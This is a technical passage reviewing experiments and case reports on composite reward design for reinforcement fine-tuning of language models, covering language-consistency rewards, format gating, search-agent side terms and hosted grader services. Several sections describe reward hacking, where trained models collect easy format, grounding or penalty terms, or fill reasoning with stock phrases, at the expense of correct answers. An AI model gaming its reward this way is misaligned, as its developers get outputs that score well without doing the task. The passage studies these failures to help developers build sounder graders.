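In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared several language rewards on the same models. They trained distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, after a short supervised phase with correct solutions in those languages. One reward, based on Mistral's Magistral, gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for staying in the language of the question, if the format is right.

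M-Thinker's training reward gives −1 to any response with the wrong language or format, even if the answer is correct. Otherwise, a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores at least 1. This reward is gated in the opposite direction from the length rewards described earlier, because the model must satisfy the language term before it can earn any reward for a correct answer.

The table gives averages over the five training languages on MMATH, a benchmark of 374 problems. Accuracy counts correct answers in any language. The strict runs shown here leave out an additional reward that M-Thinker uses.

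| Training | 1.5B: right language | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: right language | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised phase only | 23.7% | 19.2% | 14.1% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy reward, no language reward | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 65.9% |
| 0.9 for accuracy, 0.1 for language | 0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| Equal scales for accuracy and language | 39.3% | 44.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Strict rule | 99.2% | 31.7% | 99.3% | 55.6% |

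Stronger pressure to use the right language increased consistency but reduced accuracy. Compared with the accuracy-only runs, the strict rule lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the 1.5B model and 10 on the 7B model. These drops are much larger than DeepSeek's, though DeepSeek's model started with far more consistent reasoning.

These results do not fit the claim that a model maximizes the easiest term whatever its weight. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model used the right language slightly more often than it found the right answer. With a bonus of 0.1, it abandoned the right language completely, which nobody would have predicted from those base rates. With a larger language reward, it used the right language 39% of the time, so the weight had a large effect. The 7B model started out using the right language much less often than it found the right answer, yet its consistency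 rose by 62 points and its accuracy by less than two, which is also not what its base rates would suggest.

Comparing the rewards for the two strategies works better. Let p_E be the model's accuracy when it reasons in English and p_Q its accuracy in the language of the question. With the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, the language of the question earns more only if

p_E − p_Q < 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

The accuracy-only models reasoned in English, and the strictly trained models almost always used the language of the question. Their scores therefore give a rough estimate of the gap, which is 0.18 for the 1.5B model and 0.10 for the 7B model. By this estimate, English was the better choice for the smaller model and the language of the question was slightly better for the larger one, which is largely how the two models behaved.

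The consistency figures, which come from a language-detection program, are somewhat too high. Human readers found language mixing in 29% of sampled responses from the final 1.5B M-Thinker model and 7% from the final 7B model. Zhang and colleagues also picked the best of 24 checkpoints from late in each training run, which probably inflates the trained models' results.

### Starting from a model that already uses the language

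Supervised training can produce most of a model's language consistency before any language reward applies. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) translated about 2.5 million English reasoning examples into German, Italian, Spanish and French. They first trained two models to imitate the translations, separately for each language. They then used reinforcement learning with weights of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.2 for language, 0.1 for format and 0.3 for a repetition penalty.

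Before training, both models reasoned only in English. The supervised phase brought the share of reasoning in the target language to between 73% and 97%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 100% in all eight cases. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks in the target language.

| Model and language | Before training | After supervised phase | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
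| SmolLM3-3B, German | 63.5% | 55.8% | 63.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Italian | 64.9% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Spanish | 66.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B, French | 64.5% | 60.9% | 61.8% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, German | 59.9% | 42.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, Italian | 63.3% | 44.2% | 64.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, Spanish | 69.9% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, French | 67.9% | 45.4% | 58.7% |

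Accuracy rose in every reinforcement learning run while the language term reached its maximum, so the easier term did not prevent the harder one from improving. However, Gurgurov and colleagues did not train without the language reward, so they cannot rule out that accuracy would have risen further without it. They also gave the final models a system prompt that earlier versions did not get, which may account for some of the gain.

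In German and Italian, the final models matched or exceeded their starting accuracy. Gurgurov and colleagues write that the Spanish and French models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost in the supervised phase, but their figures support this only for OpenThinker3-7B in French. In Spanish, the same model regained about a third of its lost accuracy, and SmolLM3-3B regained a quarter or less in both languages.

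### Paying only when everything is right

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the separate language reward in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*. Their method, LANG, gives a reward of 1 if the language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise.

Under such a strict reward, successes are rare at first. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 23.8% of MMATH questions correctly, but only 6.0% of its responses were both correct and entirely in the language of the question. In Arabic, the figure was 0.3%. At that rate, only about 2% of groups of eight responses would contain a success. Fan and colleagues therefore began with a short supervised phase, then added part of a correct solution, in the language of the question, to the training prompts. They gradually shortened these hints until none remained.

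After this training, 28.6% of responses were correct and in the right language. Since consistency was close to 100%, overall accuracy must have been about 29%, higher than the untrained model's accuracy regardless of language. GRPO with a language reward but no hints reached 26.3% on the combined measure, so the hints account for only a small part of the improvement. GRPO without a language reward ended at 3.3%, below the starting point, as the model drifted toward English.

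### Does mixing help a model reason?

If mixing languages helps a model reason, any reward that suppresses mixing will make its reasoning worse. DeepSeek's small drop in programming performance suggests this. But in *Logic-RL*, the knights-and-knaves study discussed earlier, Xie and colleagues reported that responses without language mixing were more accurate than responses with it.

The two observations can both be true. DeepSeek changed the reward and measured the effect on the model, whereas Xie and colleagues compared responses that happened to mix languages with responses that did not. Models mix languages more on harder problems, so mixed responses would tend to be less accurate even if the mixing did no harm.

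The French results in *Think Natively* show that a model's higher accuracy when it stays in French can be misleading evidence that staying in French improves reasoning. Before this training, the 7B DeepSeek model answered about 84% of problems correctly when it stayed in French and about 60% when it did not. (These are estimates, because the published scores are averages over groups of problems.) After training, the model given the 0.1 language bonus used French 99.5% of the time and scored 57.9%, while the model trained only for accuracy abandoned French and scored 65.7%.

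Wang and colleagues tested the effect of language more directly by controlling which writing system a model could use. They blocked tokens from all other scripts during reasoning but left the final answer unrestricted. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, reasoning in Latin or Chinese script was much more accurate than reasoning in the native script. Forcing Latin script on Hindi questions improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. For English and Chinese questions, reasoning in the native script was about as accurate as unrestricted reasoning, while reasoning in the other script was less accurate.

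The same was true of French questions, but French and English share an alphabet, so a model restricted to Latin script could still have reasoned in English. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reasoning in French hurts performance.

Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one of them. The advantage in this experiment thus seems to come more from using a language the model reasons well in than from switching between languages. This would also explain why DeepSeek's language reward reduced performance so little, if its training questions were mostly in English and Chinese, the languages its models know best.

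Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, found another benefit of letting a model respond in different languages. During training, they sampled five responses to each question, four in randomly chosen languages and one with no language specified. They rewarded only accuracy and format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then averaged 70.6% on four English benchmarks, compared with 66.8% after GRPO training that used only English responses. Varying the language between responses may help a model find better solutions, but this experiment did not test whether switching languages within a response helps.

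### An easy reward or a real conflict?

A language reward could lower accuracy in two ways. The model might be worse at reasoning in the required language, so language consistency and accuracy would conflict under any training method. Or training might improve consistency at the expense of accuracy because consistency is easier to learn, even though correct answers earn a larger reward.

Methods without reinforcement learning can separate these explanations because they involve no reward. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method on MMATH in ten languages, making the model restate the question in its original language before reasoning. For the 7B DeepSeek model, consistency rose from 26% to 54% and accuracy fell from 58.6% to 48.3%. For the stronger Qwen3-4B-Thinking, consistency rose from 17% to 96% and accuracy fell less, from 78.0% to 73.4%.

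The supervised phase in *ReasonXL* supports the same conclusion. OpenThinker3-7B lost 17 to 23 points of accuracy before reinforcement learning began. SmolLM3-3B lost less, and poor training data probably doesn't explain its losses, because training it on the original English examples raised its English scores from 74.3% to 77.0%. Translation errors could still have contributed.

Most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to reflect a real conflict between accuracy and language consistency, though the conflict may not be permanent. M-Thinker adds a reward for correct solutions whose intermediate results match those of the model's own English solutions. With this reward and a second round of training, the 7B model reached 63.7% accuracy in the five training languages at 98% consistency. Its accuracy was only two points below that of the model trained for accuracy alone, though the second round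 also gave the M-Thinker model more training and allowed longer responses.

The results for each language suggest that the optimizer may also have contributed. The next table compares two 7B models from *Think Natively*, one trained with the 0.1 language bonus and one trained only for accuracy. The last two columns score both models with the same reward, 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for language, and assume correct format throughout.

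| Question language | Right language before RL | Right language with bonus | Accuracy with bonus | Accuracy without bonus | Reward with bonus | Reward without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.6% | 99.5% | 57.9% | 65.7% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Portuguese | 21.5% | 99.1% | 61.5% | 66.8% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Japanese | 13.7% | 91.2% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Thai | 4.1% | 90.2% | 50.0% | 65.8% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
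| Korean | 0.6% | 0% | 66.9% | 65.2% | 0.60 | 0.59 |

In French and Portuguese, the model lost some accuracy but earned a higher total reward, as the weights would suggest. In Korean, the model used the language so rarely at the start that it never learned to, and its accuracy did not fall. Under the strict rule, the model did learn to use Korean, with 99% consistency, probably because a correct answer in English no longer earned any reward.

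In Japanese and Thai, by contrast, the model earned most of the small language bonus but lost more than that in accuracy, so its total reward was lower than it could have earned by reasoning in English. A conflict between the goals explains why accuracy fell, but not why training settled on the behavior with the lower total reward. An optimizer that learned the easy term first and then failed to return to English would produce this result.

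The loss could have other explanations. Zhang and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had already solved at least once in the language of the question, so reasoning in Japanese or Thai may have succeeded more often in training than on the benchmark. They may also have chosen checkpoints in a way that favored language consistency. A better test would be to continue training the accuracy-only model with the 0.1 bonus. If that model kept reasoning in English on Japanese and Thai questions and earned more reward, the order of learning would be the likely cause of the loss.

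## Case reports and practice with customer-written graders

Developers who write their own graders rarely run controlled experiments. They usually change the reward after a run goes wrong and check whether the next run goes better. Verma's book describes several such cases, from training on one to eight GPUs. The cases show in detail how composite rewards fail in practice, but most are single runs, and in some, more than the reward changed.

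### Format at 1.0, accuracy at zero

Chapter 11 of the book covers runs in which the format score climbs to 1.0 while accuracy stays at zero. According to Verma, the model cannot yet solve the problems but can easily produce the format, so it learns only the format. The chapter illustrates this with a sketch of two curves rather than measurements from a run.

The same curves could also appear if the model can't solve any of the problems. Accuracy would then have stayed at zero without the format term too. Another possible cause is that the checker rejects correct answers. Verma's list of failures includes this problem, for example when the model writes a fraction in LaTeX and the checker expects a decimal. In one evaluation, a Qwen3 model used all 512 permitted tokens on reasoning before it reached its answer, and the checker took an intermediate number as the answer. With a higher token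 limit, a stricter checker and reasoning mode turned off, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%.

When accuracy is exactly zero on problems the model should sometimes solve, the checker is the first thing to test. A developer can do this in minutes by giving it known correct answers written in several ways.

The remedy in chapter 11 is to reward format only when the answer is correct. This stops training from reinforcing well-formatted wrong answers, but it cannot help a model that never gets an answer right. In chapter 32, Verma likewise recommends this gating to counter reward hacking but warns that it can make a cold start worse.

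### A search agent with five reward terms

In the most detailed case, Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main reward term was F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. A second term, the grounding reward, was for answers supported by the retrieved passages. The other three terms penalized the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The total was a weighted sum, so a wrong answer could still earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties.

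At step 500, the model answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score had reached about 0.50 and the grounding score about 88%. At step 1,302 the responses became extremely long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma concludes that the model collected the easy side terms at the expense of correct answers. The number of searches fits this explanation. By step 1,000 the model searched only about once per question, which keeps the penalties low but makes it hard to answer a question that requires two facts. (The chapter's text describes the model as searching a lot, which its own table contradicts.)

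However, other chapters describe the score of 0.50 as the F1 reward alone. If F1 held steady in training while held-out accuracy fell, the model had not given up F1 for the side terms on the training questions, and overfitting would be a better explanation. The drop could also be partly chance. Early evaluations in this project used about 36 questions from each dataset. If these averages came from six such datasets, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 8 percentage points, more than the 6.9-point drop.

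The revised reward multiplies the side terms by a gate that depends on F1:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − penalties)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the one-logit model. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Policy gradients use only the reward's value for each rollout, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable, though Verma gives differentiability as the reason the gate has to be smooth. F1's partial credit helps here because it keeps the gate at least partly open for many imperfect answers.

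This gate also switches off the penalties. A completely wrong answer scores zero whether the model searched once or repeated the same query ten times. In a later chapter on web agents, Verma recommends keeping penalties for invalid actions, unsafe actions and loops even when the task fails. But these penalties can then determine the whole advantage in groups where every attempt fails. That seems acceptable for a penalty on malformed tool calls, which prevent the model from succeeding at all, but less so for a penalty on the number of searches.

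Verma reports that the gated reward ended the hacking. The best version of the agent also used Clip-Cov, a method that limits updates on the tokens that most reduce the variety of the model's output, so its results cannot be attributed to the gate alone. A run without the gate comes closer to isolating the gate's effect. Verma says that run survived but did worse, but gives no scores for the comparison.

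Another run in the same series kept F1 and removed all the side terms. It collapsed into repeated tool calls, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. In this comparison, ungated side terms were better than none. Runs without side terms do not always collapse, though. An earlier run rewarded only for correct answers climbed steadily and then levelled off at around step 2,000. Part of that plateau came from the limit on turns rather than the reward. When Verma raised the limit to four, accuracy on questions that need several searches rose by about 15 points.

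The agent's final scores are hard to use as evidence for the gate. On the question set TriviaQA, the best version scored 66.7% in a small evaluation, but 55.6% and 44.0% in two later evaluations with 500 questions each. Verma considers the ranking of the versions reliable but does not resolve the conflict between the absolute scores. In its main comparison with other agents, the book attributes scores of 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on another set, Natural Questions, to the gated reward, but an earlier chapter gives the same two figures for a run that tested a better description of the search tool.

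### Four failed runs with separate normalization

Verma also tried normalizing the five terms separately and called the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization. The book distinguishes it from Liu and colleagues' GDPO, but the central step is the same.

| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five original terms | Failed |
| G2 | Terms for the agent's search strategy | Unstable, then crashed |
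| G3 | Gated strategy terms | No learning; ran out of memory at about step 213 |
| G4 | Terms based on the marginal value of each action | No learning by about step 250 |

One of Verma's explanations is that separate normalization diluted correctness. This is plausible if the terms had equal weights. The theorem of Ichihara and colleagues implies that each of five uncorrelated terms would then have a correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the advantage. The method allowed separate weights, so larger weights on F1 would have reduced the dilution.

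The other explanation, that the terms were correlated and so their gradients canceled, cannot be true of all of them. Good searches tend to improve both F1 and grounding, so those two terms tend to reinforce each other. Cancellation is more likely between F1 and the search penalty, because finding a better answer often takes more searches.

Verma calls the four runs a clean negative result, but one crashed, one ran out of memory and another lasted only about 250 steps, while the comparison run produced its best results at step 750. The four runs show that separate normalization did not fix this agent, but they are much weaker evidence about the method in general, which gave modest gains on tool calls in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

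### Combining graders on a hosted service

Some companies have offered reinforcement learning as a service, in which the customer supplies the prompts and the grader and the company runs the training. OpenAI's *Graders* describes several types of grader. A string check returns 0 or 1, a similarity measure compares the response with a reference text, a language model can act as judge, and customers can write their own Python function. A "multigrader" combines the scores using a formula that may include addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and functions such as `min` and `max`.

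OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives an example in which a model answers questions about a company's security policy. The response has a label, which must be "yes", "no" or "needs review", and an explanation, which a language model scores from 0 to 1. The expression is

`0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation`

A model that picks one of the three labels at random gets the label right a third of the time and earns about 0.17 on average from the label term. A response with the wrong label can still earn up to 0.5 for its explanation. If the label matters most, the customer could write `compliant * (0.5 + 0.5 * explanation)` instead, which gives any response with the wrong label a reward of zero.

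The service samples several responses to each prompt and applies what OpenAI calls "policy-gradient updates". The guide does not name the algorithm or explain how it normalizes rewards, so a customer cannot tell from it whether a term weighted 0.2 will keep its nominal influence in a group where only that term varies. Gating is safer here because when every response in a group scores zero, there are no differences for any normalization method to enlarge.

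OpenAI logs the average score of each grader in a multigrader, for both training and validation data. The guide recommends using these logs to spot a model that overfits to one grader. The averages can show that the format score is rising while the correctness score is not, but they don't show which terms vary within each group.

The service also keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average total reward on the validation set. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format, a checkpoint with 10% correct answers and 40% correct format scores 0.16, while one with 5% correct answers and perfect format scores 0.24. The service would rank the second higher, although it solves half as many problems. A gated reward would rank the first higher.

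A broken grader can also produce results that look like the pattern in chapter 11. If a customer's Python function crashes or returns an invalid value, OpenAI records a score of zero. When that function grades correctness in a weighted sum, the model would keep learning the format with no correctness signal. The service logs grader errors separately, so a customer should check those logs before concluding that the model has exploited the reward.

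A format reward may be unnecessary for structured output. The security example gives the service a JSON schema, which specifies the fields the response must contain, so the reward can measure the content rather than the format.

OpenAI is closing this service. Its fine-tuning platform no longer accepts new users, and reinforcement fine-tuning supports only o4-mini. The forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* quotes an OpenAI notice that existing customers can't create new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning could in practice end sooner, because a user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* points out that o4-mini has a shutoff date in 2026.

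Graders for evaluation have a separate timetable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on June 3, 2026, that existing evaluations on its Evals platform would become read-only on October 31 and that the platform would shut down on November 30. OpenAI recommends that customers move these graders to Promptfoo, a separate evaluation tool.

### Keyword checks

A keyword term rewards a response for containing a particular string. On OpenAI's service, the `ilike` operation does this regardless of case. Such a term takes almost no compute, but it doesn't measure what the response says about the keyword. A customer who rewards mentions of the refund policy would give "I know nothing about the refund policy" the same score as a useful explanation.

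The security example uses `eq`, which requires an exact match. If it used `ilike` instead, a response that listed all three labels would pass every time, and the reference "no" would also match "unknown" and "not sure". These failures follow from the matching rule, so a developer can find them without training a model.

There is no documented case of a model learning to exploit a keyword check in training, but OpenAI warns customers in general terms to make graders hard to exploit, and Verma lists keywords among the surface features that a model can satisfy with degenerate text. The closest measured cases involve other simple checks. In the knights-and-knaves experiments, the model filled its thinking section with stock phrases to satisfy a format rule. Li and colleagues saw a small model optimize a useless reward for negative answers, which made its answers less correct.

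How often the untrained model uses a required phrase is a poor guide to whether training will exploit a keyword term. Even if the model almost never uses the phrase at first, a few rollouts containing it can be enough for training to spread it to every response, whatever the question. A more useful test is whether a single sentence could earn the term's reward on every prompt.

### Making format depend on correctness

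The example grader pays 0.8 × correct + 0.2 × format. A developer can gate the format term by changing this to

correct × (0.8 + 0.2 × format)

Only one of the four possible outcomes changes:

| Response | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 |

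For example, a group of eight answers might contain one that is correct but badly formatted, three that are wrong but well formatted, and four that are wrong and badly formatted. With the weighted sum, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.46, the well-formatted wrong answers +0.10, and the badly formatted wrong answers −0.69. With the gate, the correct answer gets +2.65 and all seven wrong answers get −0.38, so training no longer makes well-formatted wrong answers more likely.

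If every answer in a group is wrong, every gated reward is zero, and so is every advantage. The next table shows the effect at the start of training, when 2% of responses are correct and 40% are well formatted. It assumes groups of eight, equally hard prompts and no correlation between correctness and format.

| At the start of training | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that produce an update | 98.5% | 15% |
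| Groups in which format alone determines the update | 84% | almost 0% |
| Correlation of correctness with the reward | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Correlation of format with the reward | 0.66 | 0.02 |

The gate removes the pull toward format, but at first it also removes nearly all the training signal for format. In about 93% of the groups that still produce an update, exactly one answer is correct. Under GRPO, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.8 or 1.0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The bonus for good format has little effect until groups regularly contain two or more correct answers. Before then, the model learns the format mainly if the checker requires it or if correct answers happen to be well formatted.

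Later in training, all eight answers may instead be correct, and format alone then determines the update. This does little harm when the format term only rewards a pair of tags, but the length bonuses in the earlier experiments did more harm.

Developers who run their own training can change the normalization instead. Verma's configuration template has separate settings for the algorithm, for dividing advantages by the standard deviation and for averaging the loss over tokens, so a developer who wants to leave out the division should check that setting rather than rely on the algorithm's name. Verma also warns that the libraries TRL, veRL and Open-R1 average the loss differently by default, so the same recipe can give different results in each.

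Leaving out the division restores the 4:1 weighting across groups, as the three-group calculation showed, but format still determines the update in the 84% of groups where only format varies. The gate prevents this, although most groups then produce no update.

### When the model is almost never correct

At a success rate of 2%, the gated reward still produces an update from about one group in seven. At 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a correct answer, and even in groups of 64, the share is about 6%. Training may then be too slow to be practical. OpenAI states that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve through this kind of training.

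Under GRPO, even a tiny format reward on wrong answers, meant to keep the model learning, brings back the original problem because the weight cancels when only format varies.

A better option is often to teach the format by supervised training first. For mathematics, Verma suggests a short phase with a few hundred worked solutions if the model ignores the required answer format. The effect on the example is large, even if correctness stays at 2% and the developer keeps the weighted sum:

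| Responses in the right format | Groups of eight in which only format varies |
|---|---|
| 40% | 84% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 7% |

Verma suggests reducing the format term's weight to zero once compliance reaches 95%. At that level, more than a quarter of groups still train the model on format alone, so removing or gating the term makes sense. The developer should keep measuring format afterward, in case it deteriorates.

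The developer can start with easier prompts when problems are beyond the model, since supervised training on format does not teach it to solve them. If the model solves each prompt 20% of the time instead of 2%, the share of groups of eight answers that include both right and wrong ones rises from 15% to 83%. Verma recommends prompts that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The success rate has to fall in this range for individual prompts, not just on average. The work on implicit curricula suggests that the easier prompts also need to exercise the skills that the harder ones require.

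Partial credit is another option, if it measures real progress. F1 gave the search agent's imperfect answers usefully different scores. OpenAI likewise advises customers to use scores that change gradually as answers improve. But if the model can earn partial credit without getting closer to a solution, that credit is another easy term.

These remedies sometimes fail. Verma trained Qwen3-14B to fix bugs in software repositories, a task at which it very rarely succeeded. After six versions of the setup, including one that added partial rewards, training stayed stable for 146 steps but the model did not improve. Verma concluded that the task was too hard for that model and turned to distillation, in which a stronger model scores the tokens the weaker one produces, so the weaker model gets a training signal even when every attempt fails.

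### Checks before and during training

Developers can run the most informative checks before training starts. A developer can sample eight responses from the untrained model for each of 200 prompts and save the score of every term separately, which gives the base rate of each term. If none of the 1,600 responses is correct, the true success rate is probably below 0.2%, assuming the prompts are equally hard. The developer should then fix the checker, the model or the prompts before paying for a run.

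The developer can use the same sample to estimate the share of groups in which only the easy term varies. With 200 groups, an estimate near 84% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The developer can then recalculate every reward with the gated expression, without further sampling, and count the groups that would still produce an update. This also works for a hosted service, as long as the customer can sample from the model and run the graders.

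The **correlation of each term with the total reward** is also easy to compute, but the developer should first subtract each group's average from its scores. Otherwise, the result is affected by differences between easy and hard prompts, which GRPO ignores. If the training library exposes the advantages, correlating the terms with those is better, because the total reward does not show how much normalization enlarges the differences within each group.

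Plotting each term separately during training shows whether a rise in the total reward comes from correctness. On OpenAI's service, the validation curves are more reliable than the training curves, because each training step uses different prompts. In veRL, the grader often receives only the response text and the reference answer, so Verma had to extract the search queries and retrieved passages from the text to compute the side terms. Saving those components with every response lets the developer check later what the model was doing.

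A behavior that is not part of the reward can give an earlier warning than the reward itself. In the four failed runs with separate normalization, the number of turns per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma treats a rise to 1.5 times the normal number as an alarm, but derived that threshold from these runs alone.

Finally, the developer needs a measure of **held-out quality** that the training reward does not use. For open-ended answers, OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, since a model that has exploited the grader will get high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts. The test also needs enough questions. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. These margins reflect only the choice of questions, and results also vary between training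 runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, as Verma assumes, reliably detecting a 5-point improvement would take about 16 runs of each version. Few developers can afford that many, so a single before-and-after comparison can reveal a collapse but not whether a new reward is slightly better.
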